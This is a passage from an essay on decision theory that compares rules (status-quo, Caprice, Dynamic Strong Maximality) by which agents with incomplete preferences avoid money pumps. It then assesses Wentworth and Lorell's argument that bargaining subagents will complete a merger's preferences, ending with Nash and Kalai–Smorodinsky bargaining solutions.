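An agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid a money pump without filling them, but only if it can tell which of the choices its preferences permit are safe. Several writers have proposed rules for this.

The souring and sweetening pumps are good tests of a decision rule. In both, the fame-and-love agent can swap (10, 0) for (0, 10), and if she does, she gets a second offer. In the souring pump, she may accept both offers and end up with (9, 0). In the sweetening pump, she may refuse the first swap and so never be offered (11, 0).

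### Judging one trade at a time

Under the status-quo rule, she accepts only trades she strictly prefers, so she refuses (0, 10) in both pumps. This protects her in the souring pump but makes her miss an extra unit of fame in the sweetening pump.

The status-quo rule is attractive mainly because an agent can follow it knowing only which options she prefers to her current bundle. Mandler points out that someone torn between several reasonable valuations can still say which options she prefers to a given reference point. She doesn't need to forecast later offers or keep track of earlier ones.

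Wentworth suggested the rule in *Why Subagents?*, but he no longer thinks that essay's model was right. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he explains that the model let an agent's parts trade goods directly but not make contracts with each other.

Under Thornley's rule, an agent must not choose an option if she previously turned down one she strictly prefers to it. In the souring pump, she may swap (10, 0) for (0, 10), but she must then refuse (9, 0), because she turned down (10, 0) and prefers it to (9, 0).

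Thornley argues that this rule never makes her act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she turns down (10, 0) to reach a later choice. She looks ahead, so she does this only if the later choice includes an option she does not rank below (10, 0). The rule then excludes the options she ranks below (10, 0) and leaves the rest. If she preferred an excluded option to a remaining one, then by transitivity she would rank the remaining one below (10, 0) too, and the rule would have excluded it.

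The argument depends on her foresight. If giving up (10, 0) unexpectedly left her with only (9, 0) and (8, 0) to choose from, the rule would forbid both. The rule also does not prevent the sweetening pump. If she keeps (10, 0) at the first offer, she has not previously turned down anything better, because she loses access to (11, 0) only by making that choice.

### Judging whole sequences

Thornley later proposed a broader rule, the Caprice Rule, which compares complete sequences of trades by their results. The agent must not follow a sequence if another available one leads to a result that is at least as good on every function in her utility set and better on at least one. She may choose arbitrarily among the sequences that remain.

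In the souring pump, this rules out making both trades, since they would leave her with (9, 0) and doing nothing would leave her with (10, 0). In the sweetening pump, it rules out doing nothing, so she must take the love and may then keep it or swap it for (11, 0).

The rule also protects her from the scheme in *Money-Pump Arguments* that forced her to accept a loss. She starts with (10, 0) and is offered (9, 0), (8, 0), (0, 10) and (0, 9) in turn until she accepts one. Gustafsson's rule of precaution required her to take (9, 0) at once because of where her later choices might lead. Under the Caprice Rule, she can rely on herself to refuse (0, 9) at the end, since she could have had (0, 10). She can therefore safely refuse the first two offers, and she ends up with ten units of one good or the other.

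Richard Bradley designed his rule, Strong Maximality, for preferences that may violate transitivity as well as completeness, not for money pumps. *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015) gives the example of a teacher who knows her students' abilities only roughly.

| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

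When two scores overlap, the teacher does not judge which is better. She ranks Ann above Bob, because Ann is clearly better at maths and not clearly worse at English. She ranks Bob and Carol equally, because each is clearly better at one subject. She does not rank Ann against Carol, because their scores overlap in both subjects. Transitivity would require her to rank Ann above Carol, but Bradley doesn't think she is irrational if she declines to.

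Suppose the teacher has one prize to award. The usual rule for incomplete preferences, Maximality, allows any option unless the chooser strictly prefers another available option to it, so she may choose either Ann or Carol. Bradley objects that the rule allows Carol but excludes Bob, even though the teacher considers them equally good. Under Strong Maximality, she first eliminates every option that she considers strictly worse than another. She then eliminates every option she considers equal to an eliminated one, and repeats this second step until nothing changes. This eliminates Bob and then Carol, leaving only Ann.

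Bradley proves that, with finitely many options, this procedure always leaves at least one exactly when the preferences are Suzumura consistent, meaning that no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict preference. Preferences have a transitive completion exactly when they meet this condition. All transitive preferences meet it, and for them Strong Maximality and Maximality allow the same options. Agents with utility sets have transitive preferences, so Bradley's extra step makes no difference for the kinds of members and mergers considered so far.

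Strong Maximality doesn't specify how an agent should behave over time. If the fame-and-love agent applies it to each offer separately, she is vulnerable to both pumps. If she applies it to complete plans at the start, it rules out plans that end with (9, 0), but she can still reconsider once she holds (0, 10). By then (10, 0) is no longer available, and no remaining option is better than (9, 0).

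### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen's 2023 essay *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* adds the missing condition. He wrote it to test whether an AI system could avoid exploitation while keeping the preference gaps that one of Thornley's safety proposals requires.

A decision tree shows the points at which an agent chooses, the points at which chance decides, and the final outcomes. A plan tells the agent what to do at every point it might reach. Under Dynamic Strong Maximality, or DSM, a plan is permissible at a given point exactly when

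- (a) it is strongly maximal among the plans still available, and
- (b) no other plan that satisfies (a) was more choiceworthy earlier.

"More choiceworthy" here has to mean that the other plan was acceptable at the earlier point and this one was not. A direct preference between the two plans would be too narrow a test. In the souring pump, the agent at the second offer can keep (0, 10) or take (9, 0), and she has never preferred either to the other. But keeping (0, 10) was acceptable at the start, while ending with (9, 0) was not, because (10, 0) was available then. Under condition (b), she must therefore keep the love.

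In the sweetening pump, condition (a) rules out keeping (10, 0) at the start. Once she has taken (0, 10), she may keep it or trade it for (11, 0), since both outcomes were acceptable from the beginning.

| Rule | Possible results of the souring pump | Possible results of the sweetening pump |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Maximality, offer by offer | (10, 0), (0, 10) or (9, 0) | (10, 0), (0, 10) or (11, 0) |
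| Status-quo rule | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Thornley's rule | (10, 0) or (0, 10) | (10, 0), (0, 10) or (11, 0) |
| Caprice Rule | (10, 0) or (0, 10) | (0, 10) or (11, 0) |
| DSM | (10, 0) or (0, 10) | (0, 10) or (11, 0) |

DSM never requires a choice against the agent's present preferences, because condition (b) only selects among plans that satisfy (a). It also never leaves her without a permissible plan. If she somehow has to choose between (9, 0) and (8, 0) after giving up (10, 0), Thornley's rule forbids both, but DSM requires her to take (9, 0).

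### What the propositions establish

Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing pump works on it, so that its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. An agent is opportunistic if non-forcing pumps also fail, so that it never risks accepting a sure loss or passing up a sure gain. Whether DSM achieves this depends partly on how the agent plans, and Petersen considers each standard way of planning.

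| Type of chooser | With certainty | With chance events |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, using Strong Maximality | Unexploitable (Proposition 1) | Not covered |
| Naive, using DSM | Opportunistic (Proposition 2) | Consistent over time if probabilities don't depend on plans (Proposition 3) |
| Sophisticated, using Strong Maximality | Not always opportunistic (Proposition 4) | Not covered |
| Sophisticated, using DSM | Opportunistic (Proposition 5) | Consistent over time even if probabilities depend on plans (Proposition 6) |

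A short-sighted agent considers only the current offer. A pump is forcing only if the agent strictly prefers the exploiter's choice at every step, because otherwise the agent could choose something else. If the agent ended up with something worse than it started with, those preferences would form a cycle, which Suzumura consistency excludes. Gustafsson's scheme forces a loss only on an agent that also follows the rule of precaution, so it is not a counterexample.

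A naive chooser starts on the plan it likes best and reconsiders at every point, never asking whether it will carry the plan out. According to Proposition 2, a plan is permissible under DSM at the start if and only if its remainder is permissible later. The chooser can therefore reach every outcome that was acceptable at the start and no others.

A sophisticated chooser works backwards. It predicts what it would choose at the last points in the tree, discards plans it would not carry out, and then makes its earlier choices. When there are ties or gaps, the agent cannot predict a single choice, so the method must be extended. Wlodek Rabinowicz splits the problem into one version for each choice the agent might make, solves each version, and compares the solutions.

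Strong Maximality is not enough for this kind of chooser. Petersen attributes the failure to backward induction comparing only the options available at a given point. Adding another option can eliminate one of two acceptable options and leave the other. In the souring pump, for instance, bringing back (10, 0) eliminates (9, 0) but not (0, 10), and a chooser who considers only the second offer misses this. DSM restores the earlier comparison.

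The results for chance events need two further assumptions. First, under each function in its utility set, the agent values a plan by averaging the values of what it would do after each chance event, weighted by the event's probability. Second, its preferences between the same continuations do not change as it moves through the tree. Suppose a fair coin lands heads and the agent strictly prefers some alternative to the rest of its plan. It could have planned that alternative for heads and kept its plan for tails. The new plan would have been better by half the difference on every function, so the original plan was never acceptable.

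This reasoning assumes that rewriting the plan for heads does not change the chance of heads, an assumption Petersen calls plan-independent probabilities. It holds for coins and weather, but it can fail when the agent deals with someone who predicts her behaviour. Suppose a neighbour will double her ten units of fame only if he expects her to give him one unit afterwards. If she plans to keep all twenty, he is less likely to double the ten.

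Proposition 6 drops Proposition 3's assumption that probabilities are plan-independent, because a sophisticated chooser has already discarded the plans it would not carry out. If the fame-and-love agent knows that she would keep all twenty units, she does not count on the neighbour's offer. Proposition 6 therefore guarantees only that she does as well as possible among the plans she would follow through. She misses nine extra units of fame, but so would an agent with complete preferences who reasons the same way.

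A resolute chooser could end up with nineteen units. It picks a plan at the start and carries it out even when it would later prefer to deviate. Petersen gives no separate proof for resolute choosers because they never carry out a plan that they considered worse than another available plan when they chose.

Sticking to a plan also helps when nobody is predicting anything. Suppose the agent has (10, 0), and a coin flip determines whether she can swap it for 15 units of love or for 6. Her preferences have a gap between (10, 0) and each of these offers.

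| Plan | Expected fame | Expected love | Value at t = 1/2 | Value at t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never swap | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| swap only for 15 | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 20 |
| swap only for 6 | 5 | 3 | 6.5 | 11 |
| swap for either | 0 | 10.5 | 5.25 | 21 |

Swapping only for 6 is worse than swapping only for 15 at every t, and the other three plans are acceptable. If the offer turns out to be 6, she may accept it, because always swapping is an acceptable plan. If it turns out to be 15, she may refuse it, because never swapping is also acceptable. But if she would do both, she is following the plan of swapping only for 6, which is not acceptable.

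Petersen's proofs show that each choice DSM permits an agent continues some plan that was acceptable at the start, but not that her choices on different branches continue the same plan. An agent who waits to see the coin and then chooses at random whether to swap gets 5 units of fame and 5.25 of love on average, which is also worse than swapping only for 15. She can avoid this by choosing one plan before the coin lands and keeping to it. With these offers, that never requires her to act against her preferences.

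### Is it a fault to depend on the past?

Under Thornley's rule, the Caprice Rule and DSM, two agents with the same preferences and the same options may have to choose differently. Someone who gave up (10, 0) for (0, 10) must refuse to swap it for (9, 0), while someone who received (0, 10) as a gift may make that swap. This violates Decision-Tree Separability, which Gustafsson defends by treating abandoned options as sunk costs.

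But someone who keeps funding a failing project because of what she has already spent acts against her present preferences and ends up worse off. An agent who follows DSM uses the past to choose between plans only when her present preferences don't settle the choice.

A more general reply is that no rule can avoid the risk of loss and preserve gaps in behaviour unless it considers something besides the two options at hand. Suppose an agent's choice between two bundles depends on nothing else, not even on which one it holds. If it sometimes picks (10, 0) over (0, 10) and sometimes the reverse, then it must always pick (11, 0) over (0, 10). Otherwise it could go from (11, 0) to (0, 10) and then to (10, 0). It must also always pick (0, 10) over (9, 0), or it could go from (10, 0) to (0, 10) and then to (9, 0). One unit more or less of fame therefore settles its choice every time, as it would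 for an agent that is indifferent between (10, 0) and (0, 10). If it instead always picks the same one, it behaves as if it preferred that bundle. Its behaviour shows no gap in either case.

Even the status-quo rule depends on the past in this sense, because an agent that follows it keeps whichever of (10, 0) and (0, 10) it received first. Anyone who accepts Separability as a requirement of rationality will take all this as an argument for completeness. But those who think gaps can be reasonable have at least as good a reason to reject Separability, since an agent that violates it in this way ends up with nothing worse by its own standards.

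Dependence on the past does make such an agent harder to predict. Outsiders need to know its preferences, its present options, and what it has given up.

### How much the agent has to foresee

An agent can avoid the loss in the souring pump through memory alone. Even if she did not foresee the offer of (9, 0), she only has to remember that she once had (10, 0). Memory is not enough to ensure that she avoids missed gains. If she does not know that (11, 0) will follow (0, 10), none of these rules requires her to take (0, 10).

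Petersen replies that complete preferences would not help. An agent that values every bundle at x + y is indifferent between (10, 0) and (0, 10), so it may also keep the fame and later regret it. He blames the mistake on the agent's ignorance, not its gaps. For trees that turn out to be larger than the agent thought, he proposes an extended rule, Global-DSM, which also forbids choosing an option worse than one the agent earlier knew it could have had.

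More often, the agent will have some idea of which offers may come. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that someone will offer her (11, 0) after she takes (0, 10). If she plans to take (0, 10) and then accept (11, 0) if it is offered, she can expect 5.5 units of fame and 5 of love. This plan is worth 8 at t = 1/2 and 15.5 at t = 2, while keeping her fame is worth 10 at both. Neither plan is better at both values of t, so her preferences leave a gap between them, and she may follow either.

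A critic of Thornley's proposal objected to this kind of result. If she keeps (10, 0), her outcome is worse than (11, 0) if the offer comes and not better than (0, 10) if it does not. The critic thought a sensible agent should therefore not keep the fame. Thornley answered that this principle leads to cyclic preferences. Let L be a gamble that pays (0, 9) on heads and (11, 0) on tails, and let M pay (9, 0) on heads and (0, 11) on tails.

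| The principle ranks | above | Comparison on heads | Comparison on tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 10) | L | better | gap |
| L | (10, 0) | gap | better |
| (10, 0) | M | better | gap |
| M | (0, 10) | gap | better |

An agent that accepted the principle would therefore prefer (0, 10) to L, L to (10, 0), (10, 0) to M, and M to (0, 10). These preferences form a cycle, so Gustafsson's money pump for cyclic preferences would work on the agent. Thornley's answer is convincing, because the principle treats a gap as if it were a tie.

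Wentworth doubts that small decision trees are a good model of a world in which agents rarely know which trades are coming. Petersen answers that his propositions hold for trees of any size, as long as some tree represents the agent's situation. But large trees can be hard to search, since thirty offers in a row that the agent can accept or refuse allow more than a billion sequences of choices.

But an agent does not have to examine them all. It can pick one valuation from inside its range, such as x + y, and follow a plan that maximises it. No available plan is better than that one at every t. In the example with the coin, an agent using x + y swaps only for 15. The agent does, however, have to keep the same valuation throughout the tree. If it uses t = 1.5 for the first offer in the souring pump and t = 0.8 for the second, it swaps 10 for 15 and then 8 for 9, and ends up with (9, 0).

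### What a merger would have to build in

A merger needs everything a single agent needs, and it also has to get its members to act on one plan. In the earlier example, two members valued bundles at x + y/2 and x + 2y, and each vetoed some of the trades that would have led from (10, 0) through (0, 19), (37, 0) and (0, 73) to (145, 0). If they apply their vetoes to complete plans instead, the only acceptable plans are those that end with (0, 73) or (145, 0), because both members prefer (145, 0) to the other three bundles.

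The members must also give up their vetoes over the individual steps. The member at t = 2 would rather stop at (0, 73), which is worth 146 to him, than go on to (145, 0). If the other member expects him to stop there, she will refuse to give up (37, 0), because (0, 73) is worth only 36.5 to her. A plan that ends at (145, 0) helps them only if he can't back out before the last trade.

All parts of the merger must also share its memory. Suppose one office of the merged organisation swaps (10, 0) for (0, 10), and another office is later offered (9, 0). If the second office knows only the merger's preferences, it may accept. The record can be short, because once it contains (10, 0), it need not contain anything worse, such as (9, 0). Alternatively, the merger could record only the plan it has adopted, but then it would also need instructions for events the plan does not cover.

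Finally, something has to determine which acceptable plan the merger follows. As Bradley remarks, preferences can explain why an agent did not choose certain options, but usually not why it chose one permissible option over another. Habit or whim may be enough to settle the choice for a single agent, but in a merger the choice may decide which member benefits.

Choosing by coin toss can leave every member worse off. The two business partners both prefer C, worth 6 to each, to a coin toss between A and B, worth 5 to each on average. But if the partnership acts only on shared preferences, A, B and C are all acceptable, so it might toss that coin anyway. Picking one of the three at random gives each partner about 5.3 on average, which is still less than C. The Caprice Rule allows an agent to choose at random among the remaining sequences, so a merged agent that follows it has to count the random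 choice as a plan and check that no other plan is better for everyone.

Taking turns has the same weakness. If the partners face this choice twice and pick A the first time and B the second, each gets 10 in total, whereas picking C both times would give each 12. Taking turns at each offer within a tree is worse, because it amounts to changing the valuation halfway through. To avoid such losses, the partners have to agree on one plan for both choices before making the first one.

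## Would bargaining complete the merger's preferences?

Members who need to agree on a plan might also agree to fill the gaps in their shared preferences. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that members who can veto each other's trades will keep giving up vetoes by contract until the group's preferences are complete. If they are right, the members of a merger with incomplete preferences have not finished negotiating.

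### Trading away vetoes

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the argument with a pizza that the two of them have to share.

| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Three times, someone offers to exchange John and David's current pizza for a different one, chosen at random, and either of them can veto the exchange. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any exchange of mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes any exchange of anchovy for pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

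Before the offers begin, John and David could sign a contract in which John gives up his veto over swapping mushroom for anchovy and David gives up his over swapping anchovy for pepperoni. Together they would then rank the toppings, from best to worst, as sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. This could be a bad deal for David. If they often get the chance to swap anchovy for pepperoni but seldom mushroom for anchovy, he mostly loses anchovy, which he likes, and gets little in return.

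Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising the contract. When John and David sign, one random draw determines whether John gives up his veto for good, and another determines whether David does. They set the two probabilities so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as they would without a contract. The contract then only replaces some mushroom with pepperoni, which both of them want.

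If they start with cheese and each offer is equally likely to be any of the other four toppings, John should always give up his veto, and David should give up his with probability 2/3.

| Final pizza (chances out of 64) | No contract | Both give up their vetoes | Randomised contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Pepperoni | 14 | 19 | 17 |
| Sausage | 37 | 37 | 37 |
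| David's expected utility | 3.23 | 3.25 | 3.28 |
| John's expected utility | 3.23 | 3.34 | 3.28 |

The plain contract benefits both, but nearly all of the gain goes to John. The randomised contract has the further advantage that they can write it without knowing each other's utilities, because anyone who prefers pepperoni to mushroom gains from it, however much he likes or dislikes anchovy.

The same method works whenever both swaps have some chance of coming up. If the plain contract makes anchovy more common than before, they can lower the probability that John gives up his veto. If it makes anchovy rarer, they can lower the probability that David gives up his. The frequency of anchovy changes continuously with these probabilities, so at some point it returns to its original value.

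### From a contract to a utility function

Wentworth and Lorell call a group's preferences strongly incomplete if it prefers one option to another but has no preference between a third option and either of them. Pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy fit this pattern, as do the original law career, the improved law career and the clarinet career in Raz's example.

If the pattern never occurs, the group can treat its remaining gaps as ties. Suppose the draw leaves David with his veto. The pair then have no preference between anchovy and pepperoni, but they rank both below sausage and above mushroom, so they can safely give the two the same number. In general, the group can sort its options into sets so that it has no preferences within a set but ranks any two sets in a definite order. Numbering the sets in that order gives a utility function.

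Wentworth and Lorell conclude from these two results that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, because members who hold them can always gain from a further contract. On their account, only preferences with a utility function are stable. One commenter objected that the randomised contract can still waste opportunities. If offers to leave anchovy come three times as often as offers to reach it, the pair accept only a third of the offers to leave, so they often stay at anchovy when they could have gone on to pepperoni. Wentworth replied that the argument only needs some contract that improves on strongly incomplete preferences, even if it isn't the best one.

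The utility function John and David end up with ranks only the five toppings. Jesse Richardson pointed out in the comments that removing strong incompleteness is not enough for expected utility, which also requires independence. Suppose they number the toppings from 0 to 4 in their agreed order and maximise the expected number. They would choose pepperoni, which scores 3, over a gamble with a 60% chance of sausage and a 40% chance of mushroom, which scores 2.8 on average. But both prefer the gamble. Its expected utility is 2.8 for David, who gets 2 from pepperoni, and 3.2 for John, who gets 3 from pepperoni.

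To rank lotteries without overriding such shared preferences, John and David need weights of the kind in Harsanyi's theorem. Their agreed order allows John's utility any weight between half and twice that of David's. The contract does not determine whether they prefer anchovy or a coin toss between pepperoni and mushroom. They prefer the coin toss if John's utility has more weight than David's, and anchovy if it has less.

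The remaining gaps also stop being harmless once lotteries count as options. If David keeps his veto, the pair have no preference between anchovy and pepperoni, and they still have none if the anchovy comes with a 1% chance of getting sausage instead, so their preferences are again strongly incomplete. Wentworth and Lorell assume a finite number of options, so their argument does not cover the full set of lotteries over the toppings.

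### Two offers that someone would veto

The same kind of contract can help two members who value bundles at x + y/2 and x + 2y. Suppose they jointly own some fame and love and expect one trade offer. With probability p it will be a fame offer, which gives 1.2 units of fame for one of love. Otherwise it will be a love offer, which gives 1.2 units of love for one of fame.

| Offer | Gain at t = 1/2 | Gain at t = 2 |
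|---|---|---|
| Fame offer | 0.7 | −0.8 |
| Love offer | −0.4 | 1.4 |

The member at t = 2 would veto the fame offer, and the member at t = 1/2 would veto the love offer, so without a contract they never trade. If they commit themselves in advance to accept whichever offer comes, the expected gain is

0.7p − 0.4(1 − p) = 1.1p − 0.4 at t = 1/2, and

−0.8p + 1.4(1 − p) = 1.4 − 2.2p at t = 2.

The first expression is positive when p is more than 4/11, and the second when p is less than 7/11. The gain is linear in t, so the commitment is better at every t from 1/2 to 2 exactly when p is between these two values. At p = 1/2, the expected gain is a tenth of a unit of each good.

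Outside that window, they have to accept the more frequent offer only some of the time. If 80% of offers are fame offers and they accept everything, the member at t = 2 expects to lose 0.36. If they instead accept every love offer and only a quarter of the fame offers, they make the two trades equally often and expect to gain 0.04 units of each good. Both members benefit as long as the ratio of accepted fame offers to accepted love offers is between 4/7 and 7/4. If they accept every love offer, this means accepting fame offers with a probability between 1/7 and 7/16.

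When p is 0 or 1, only one kind of offer comes, and no contract can compensate the member whom that offer harms. Lorell acknowledged the corresponding gap in the pizza argument, which fails if the pair can never swap mushroom for anchovy. Wentworth answered that the group then loses nothing by completing its preferences, because the added preference concerns a trade that never comes up. That may be true, but it gives the members no reason to complete the group's preferences.

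### An efficient plan is less than a complete preference

We also have a more general reason to expect members who bargain well to act like a single utility maximiser. Each plan the merger could follow gives every member some expected utility, so we can represent the plan as a point with one coordinate per member. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) defines the feasible set of a bargaining game as a set of such points, with players who randomise over their own actions. A merger can also choose between two complete plans by tossing a coin with any bias, so it can reach every point on the line between them, and its feasible set is convex.

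A plan is efficient if no other plan is better for every member. The points that would be better for everyone than an efficient plan lie outside the feasible set, and a flat boundary separates the two. The direction perpendicular to that boundary gives each member a non-negative weight, and the efficient plan maximises the weighted sum of the members' expected utilities. These are proper weights for lotteries, unlike the numbers that John and David attached to their toppings.

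But the boundary belongs to one feasible set, and the boundary in another problem may have a different slope. In the earlier market, where 80% of offers are fame offers, the efficient plans that both members prefer to no trade accept all love offers and a fraction of the fame offers. A merger that maximises x + t·y does that only if it is indifferent to fame offers, which requires t = 1.2. In a market where 80% of offers are love offers, the members would accept all fame offers and a fraction of the love offers, which requires t = 5/6. If they negotiate a separate contract in each market, each contract is efficient, but no single valuation is consistent with both.

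The members could do better by signing a contract before they know which market they will face. Suppose the two markets are equally likely. If the members agree in advance to accept every offer, they can expect to gain 0.1 units of each good. If they wait and then sign the balanced contract for the market they face, which accepts a quarter of the more frequent offers, they can expect only 0.04. The early contract maximises x + y in both markets. More generally, an efficient plan for everything the members think might happen uses the same weights in every case, because the cases are parts of one larger problem.

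This is the best case for Wentworth and Lorell's conclusion, and it makes bargaining before the facts are known look much more important than bargaining over each trade. But it still yields a plan rather than a preference. The members can carry out the early contract with as many gaps in their preferences as before, and so can a merger that follows the Caprice Rule or DSM. We can tell whether the merger has adopted x + y only when it faces an offer that the contract does not cover. It would then have to go back to its members if it had only a plan, but not if it had complete preferences.

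### How much the members know about future trades

Thornley replied to Wentworth and Lorell that their contract improves only on the status-quo rule. A merger that follows the Caprice Rule makes the same improvement without a contract. In the example with two offers, it would compare accepting both with refusing both, and at p = 1/2 it would choose to accept both.

He argued that an agent able to foresee its trades can avoid the loss without changing its preferences, while one that can't foresee them never learns that it missed anything and so has no reason to change. The argument then applies only if someone with foresight chooses the preferences of an agent without it. Wentworth and Lorell had already noticed that their members, oddly, think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. They suggested that a designer, evolution or the training of an AI system might supply the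 foresight, or that one could restate the argument in terms of each pizza's value given the offers still to come.

Wentworth answered that looking ahead isn't enough if future trades are uncertain. When someone offers John and David anchovy for their mushroom pizza, they don't know whether anyone will later offer them pepperoni. Thornley replied that chance events in the decision tree can represent this uncertainty.

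Thornley is more convincing on this point, because members need the same knowledge to write a contract as they do to choose a good plan. Accepting both offers is an improvement at every t only if p lies between 4/11 and 7/11, and John and David can keep the frequency of anchovy constant only if they know how often each swap will come up.

Wentworth also replied that in all of Thornley's examples, the agent is at best indifferent between keeping the gaps in its preferences and filling them. He suspected that this was because small decision trees rule out most trades, and that an agent in a larger world would gain more from completing its preferences. A larger world does offer more gains, but an agent that plans over the larger tree can collect them without completing its preferences. The advantage of a complete preference is convenience, since the merger can apply a formula such as x + y to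 any offer without searching for a plan.

Thornley also doubted that a far-sighted designer would always benefit from completing the preferences of a short-sighted agent. Suppose there are two equally likely cases:

- The agent can take (10, 0) at once, or take (0, 10) and then exchange it for (11, 0).
- The agent can take (0, 10) at once, or take (10, 0) and then exchange it for (0, 11).

If the agent picks (10, 0) over (0, 10) with probability q in both cases, it misses the better bundle with probability ½q + ½(1 − q), which is ½ for any q, so making it always prefer one of the two bundles does not help.

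This works for an agent that picks at random, but a merger whose members have vetoes keeps what it already holds. If it holds (10, 0) in one case and (0, 10) in the other, it refuses the exchange in both and always misses the better bundle. If it valued bundles at x + 1.05y, it would trade (10, 0) for (0, 10) and then for (11, 0) in the first case, and keep (0, 10) in the second. It would gain half a unit of fame on average and lose nothing. So Wentworth and Lorell are right about groups that vote on one trade at a time, which may well include most committees, but their argument is much weaker against a merger that can vote on plans.

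### Beliefs and private information

Wentworth and Lorell assume that the members agree on how likely each offer is. Suppose instead that each member is pessimistic. The member at t = 1/2 expects 80% of offers to be love offers, and the member at t = 2 expects 80% to be fame offers. To satisfy the member at t = 1/2, the members would have to be more than twice as likely to accept a fame offer as a love offer. Satisfying the member at t = 2 would require the reverse, so no choice of acceptance probabilities works for both.

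As Wentworth and Lorell note, different beliefs also make bets possible. Suppose the members agree to accept every offer, and each agrees to give the other one unit of privately owned fame whenever the offer he likes comes up. The member at t = 1/2 then expects to gain 0.42, and the member at t = 2 expects to gain 0.24. The bet restores the agreement, but the members need something of their own to bet.

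If they expect many offers, they can also avoid the question of frequencies by alternating between the two kinds of trade. After accepting a fame or love offer, they accept nothing until an offer of the other kind comes. Each completed pair of trades leaves them with 0.2 more units of both goods. The only risk is that the second trade never comes, and the member who loses from the first trade still expects to gain overall if he puts the chance of the second above 4/7. With four more offers to come, even the two pessimists put it at 59%. This contract lets the members cooperate, but it doesn't complete the merger's preferences, because the merger can accept a fame offer one day and refuse the same offer the next, depending on which trade it made last.

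Another commenter raised the problem of private information. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a seller and a buyer who each know only their own valuation of a good, where it is uncertain whether the buyer values it more. They proved that no voluntary arrangement without an outside subsidy can guarantee a sale whenever it would benefit both. Each side has a reason to misstate its valuation to get a better price, so some worthwhile sales fall through.

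Members who bargain over a merger have the same incentive to misreport their rates. Suppose 80% of offers are fame offers, and the members split the difference between the lowest and highest share of them that both would agree to accept. If one member's rate is t = 1/2 and the other's is t = 1.3, they accept 57% of the fame offers. If the second member pretends that his rate is 2, they accept only 29% of them, and his own expected gain rises from 0.066 to 0.089.

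The false claim shifts the terms in his favour but doesn't destroy the agreement, because any two members who want both goods gain from a balanced contract that gives them more of each. Myerson and Satterthwaite's buyer and seller have no contract that is sure to suit them both. Private information is therefore most dangerous to a merger when every possible contract might harm someone. Myerson later extended a standard bargaining solution to such cases in *Cooperative games with incomplete information* (1984). His solution is efficient and equitable on "virtual" utility scales, which adjust each party's utility for the difficulty of getting that party to reveal what it knows.

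### Costs and enforcement

The gains from a contract may also be too small to justify making it. In the pizza example, each of the two gains less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 4, so they would not spend long negotiating. Wentworth and Lorell observe that most economists deny that a market as a whole acts like one utility maximiser. If the economists are right, traders could gain from contracts that complete the market's preferences, and a third party could earn a share of the gains by arranging them. Wentworth and Lorell ask why nobody has become rich this way. Legal fees and private information are possible reasons. Another is the difficulty of explaining to customers what such a contract would do for them. Wentworth and Lorell expect this explaining to be most of the work of arranging the contracts.

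The members must also be willing to keep the contract once an offer arrives. When a fame offer comes, the member at t = 2 loses 0.8 by keeping his word. If no more offers will come, he will use his veto unless someone can stop him. If more will come, using his veto will lead the other member to go back to using hers. At p = 1/2 the contract is worth 0.3 to him for each future offer, so he keeps his word if he expects at least 8/3 more offers. The member at t = 1/2 loses 0.4 on a love offer and expects 0.15 from each future offer, which gives the same threshold. The contract is therefore self-enforcing as long as the chance of another offer is always at least 8/11.

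Repeated dealings can't enforce every agreement. A commenter imagined two people slowly dying on a desert island, who know that a boat may come with room for only one, and expected them to fight. Both would do better with a randomised contract, such as a coin toss, than with a fight that might kill them. But whoever loses the toss will die if he keeps the agreement, and he has no future dealings with the other person that would give him a reason to keep it.

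### Which completion would they choose?

Members who can make binding contracts at no cost still have to choose one, and they will disagree about which. In the pizza example, both gain if John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with any probability between 5/12 and 1. David prefers a lower probability and John a higher one. Wentworth and Lorell remark that only a bargaining problem remains at this stage, and they expect complete preferences unless bargaining breaks down.

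*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes the standard form of the problem. There is a set of feasible pairs of utilities and a disagreement point, which is what the parties get if they fail to agree. The Nash solution picks the feasible pair that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point. It is the only solution that satisfies four conditions:

- The outcome is efficient.
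- It treats identical parties identically.
- It does not depend on the scale of anyone's utilities.
- It does not change when other feasible outcomes that the parties would not have chosen disappear.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution replaces the last condition with monotonicity. It gives each party the same fraction of the most that party could gain.

Neither solution depends on the utility scales, so both avoid the problem that made Harsanyi's weights arbitrary. They depend on the disagreement point instead, and they often give different outcomes. Suppose the shop has run out of sausage, and John and David will get cheese if they can't agree.

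| Solution | What they get | David | John | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 2/3 chance of pepperoni, 1/3 chance of anchovy | 2.33 | 2.33 | 5.44 |

Each could get at most 3, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them equal shares. The Nash solution favours John, because he loses two units for every unit that David gains as they move from pepperoni towards anchovy. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) similarly says that, in general, the Nash solution responds more strongly to one player's bargaining advantage. It also mentions some experimental evidence that people prefer outcomes closer to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

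The parties may be unable to settle on either solution, and bargaining theory does not force them to. Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, study bargaining rules that remain incomplete. They begin with weighted Nash solutions, which maximise a product such as

(David's gain)^w × (John's gain)^(1 − w)

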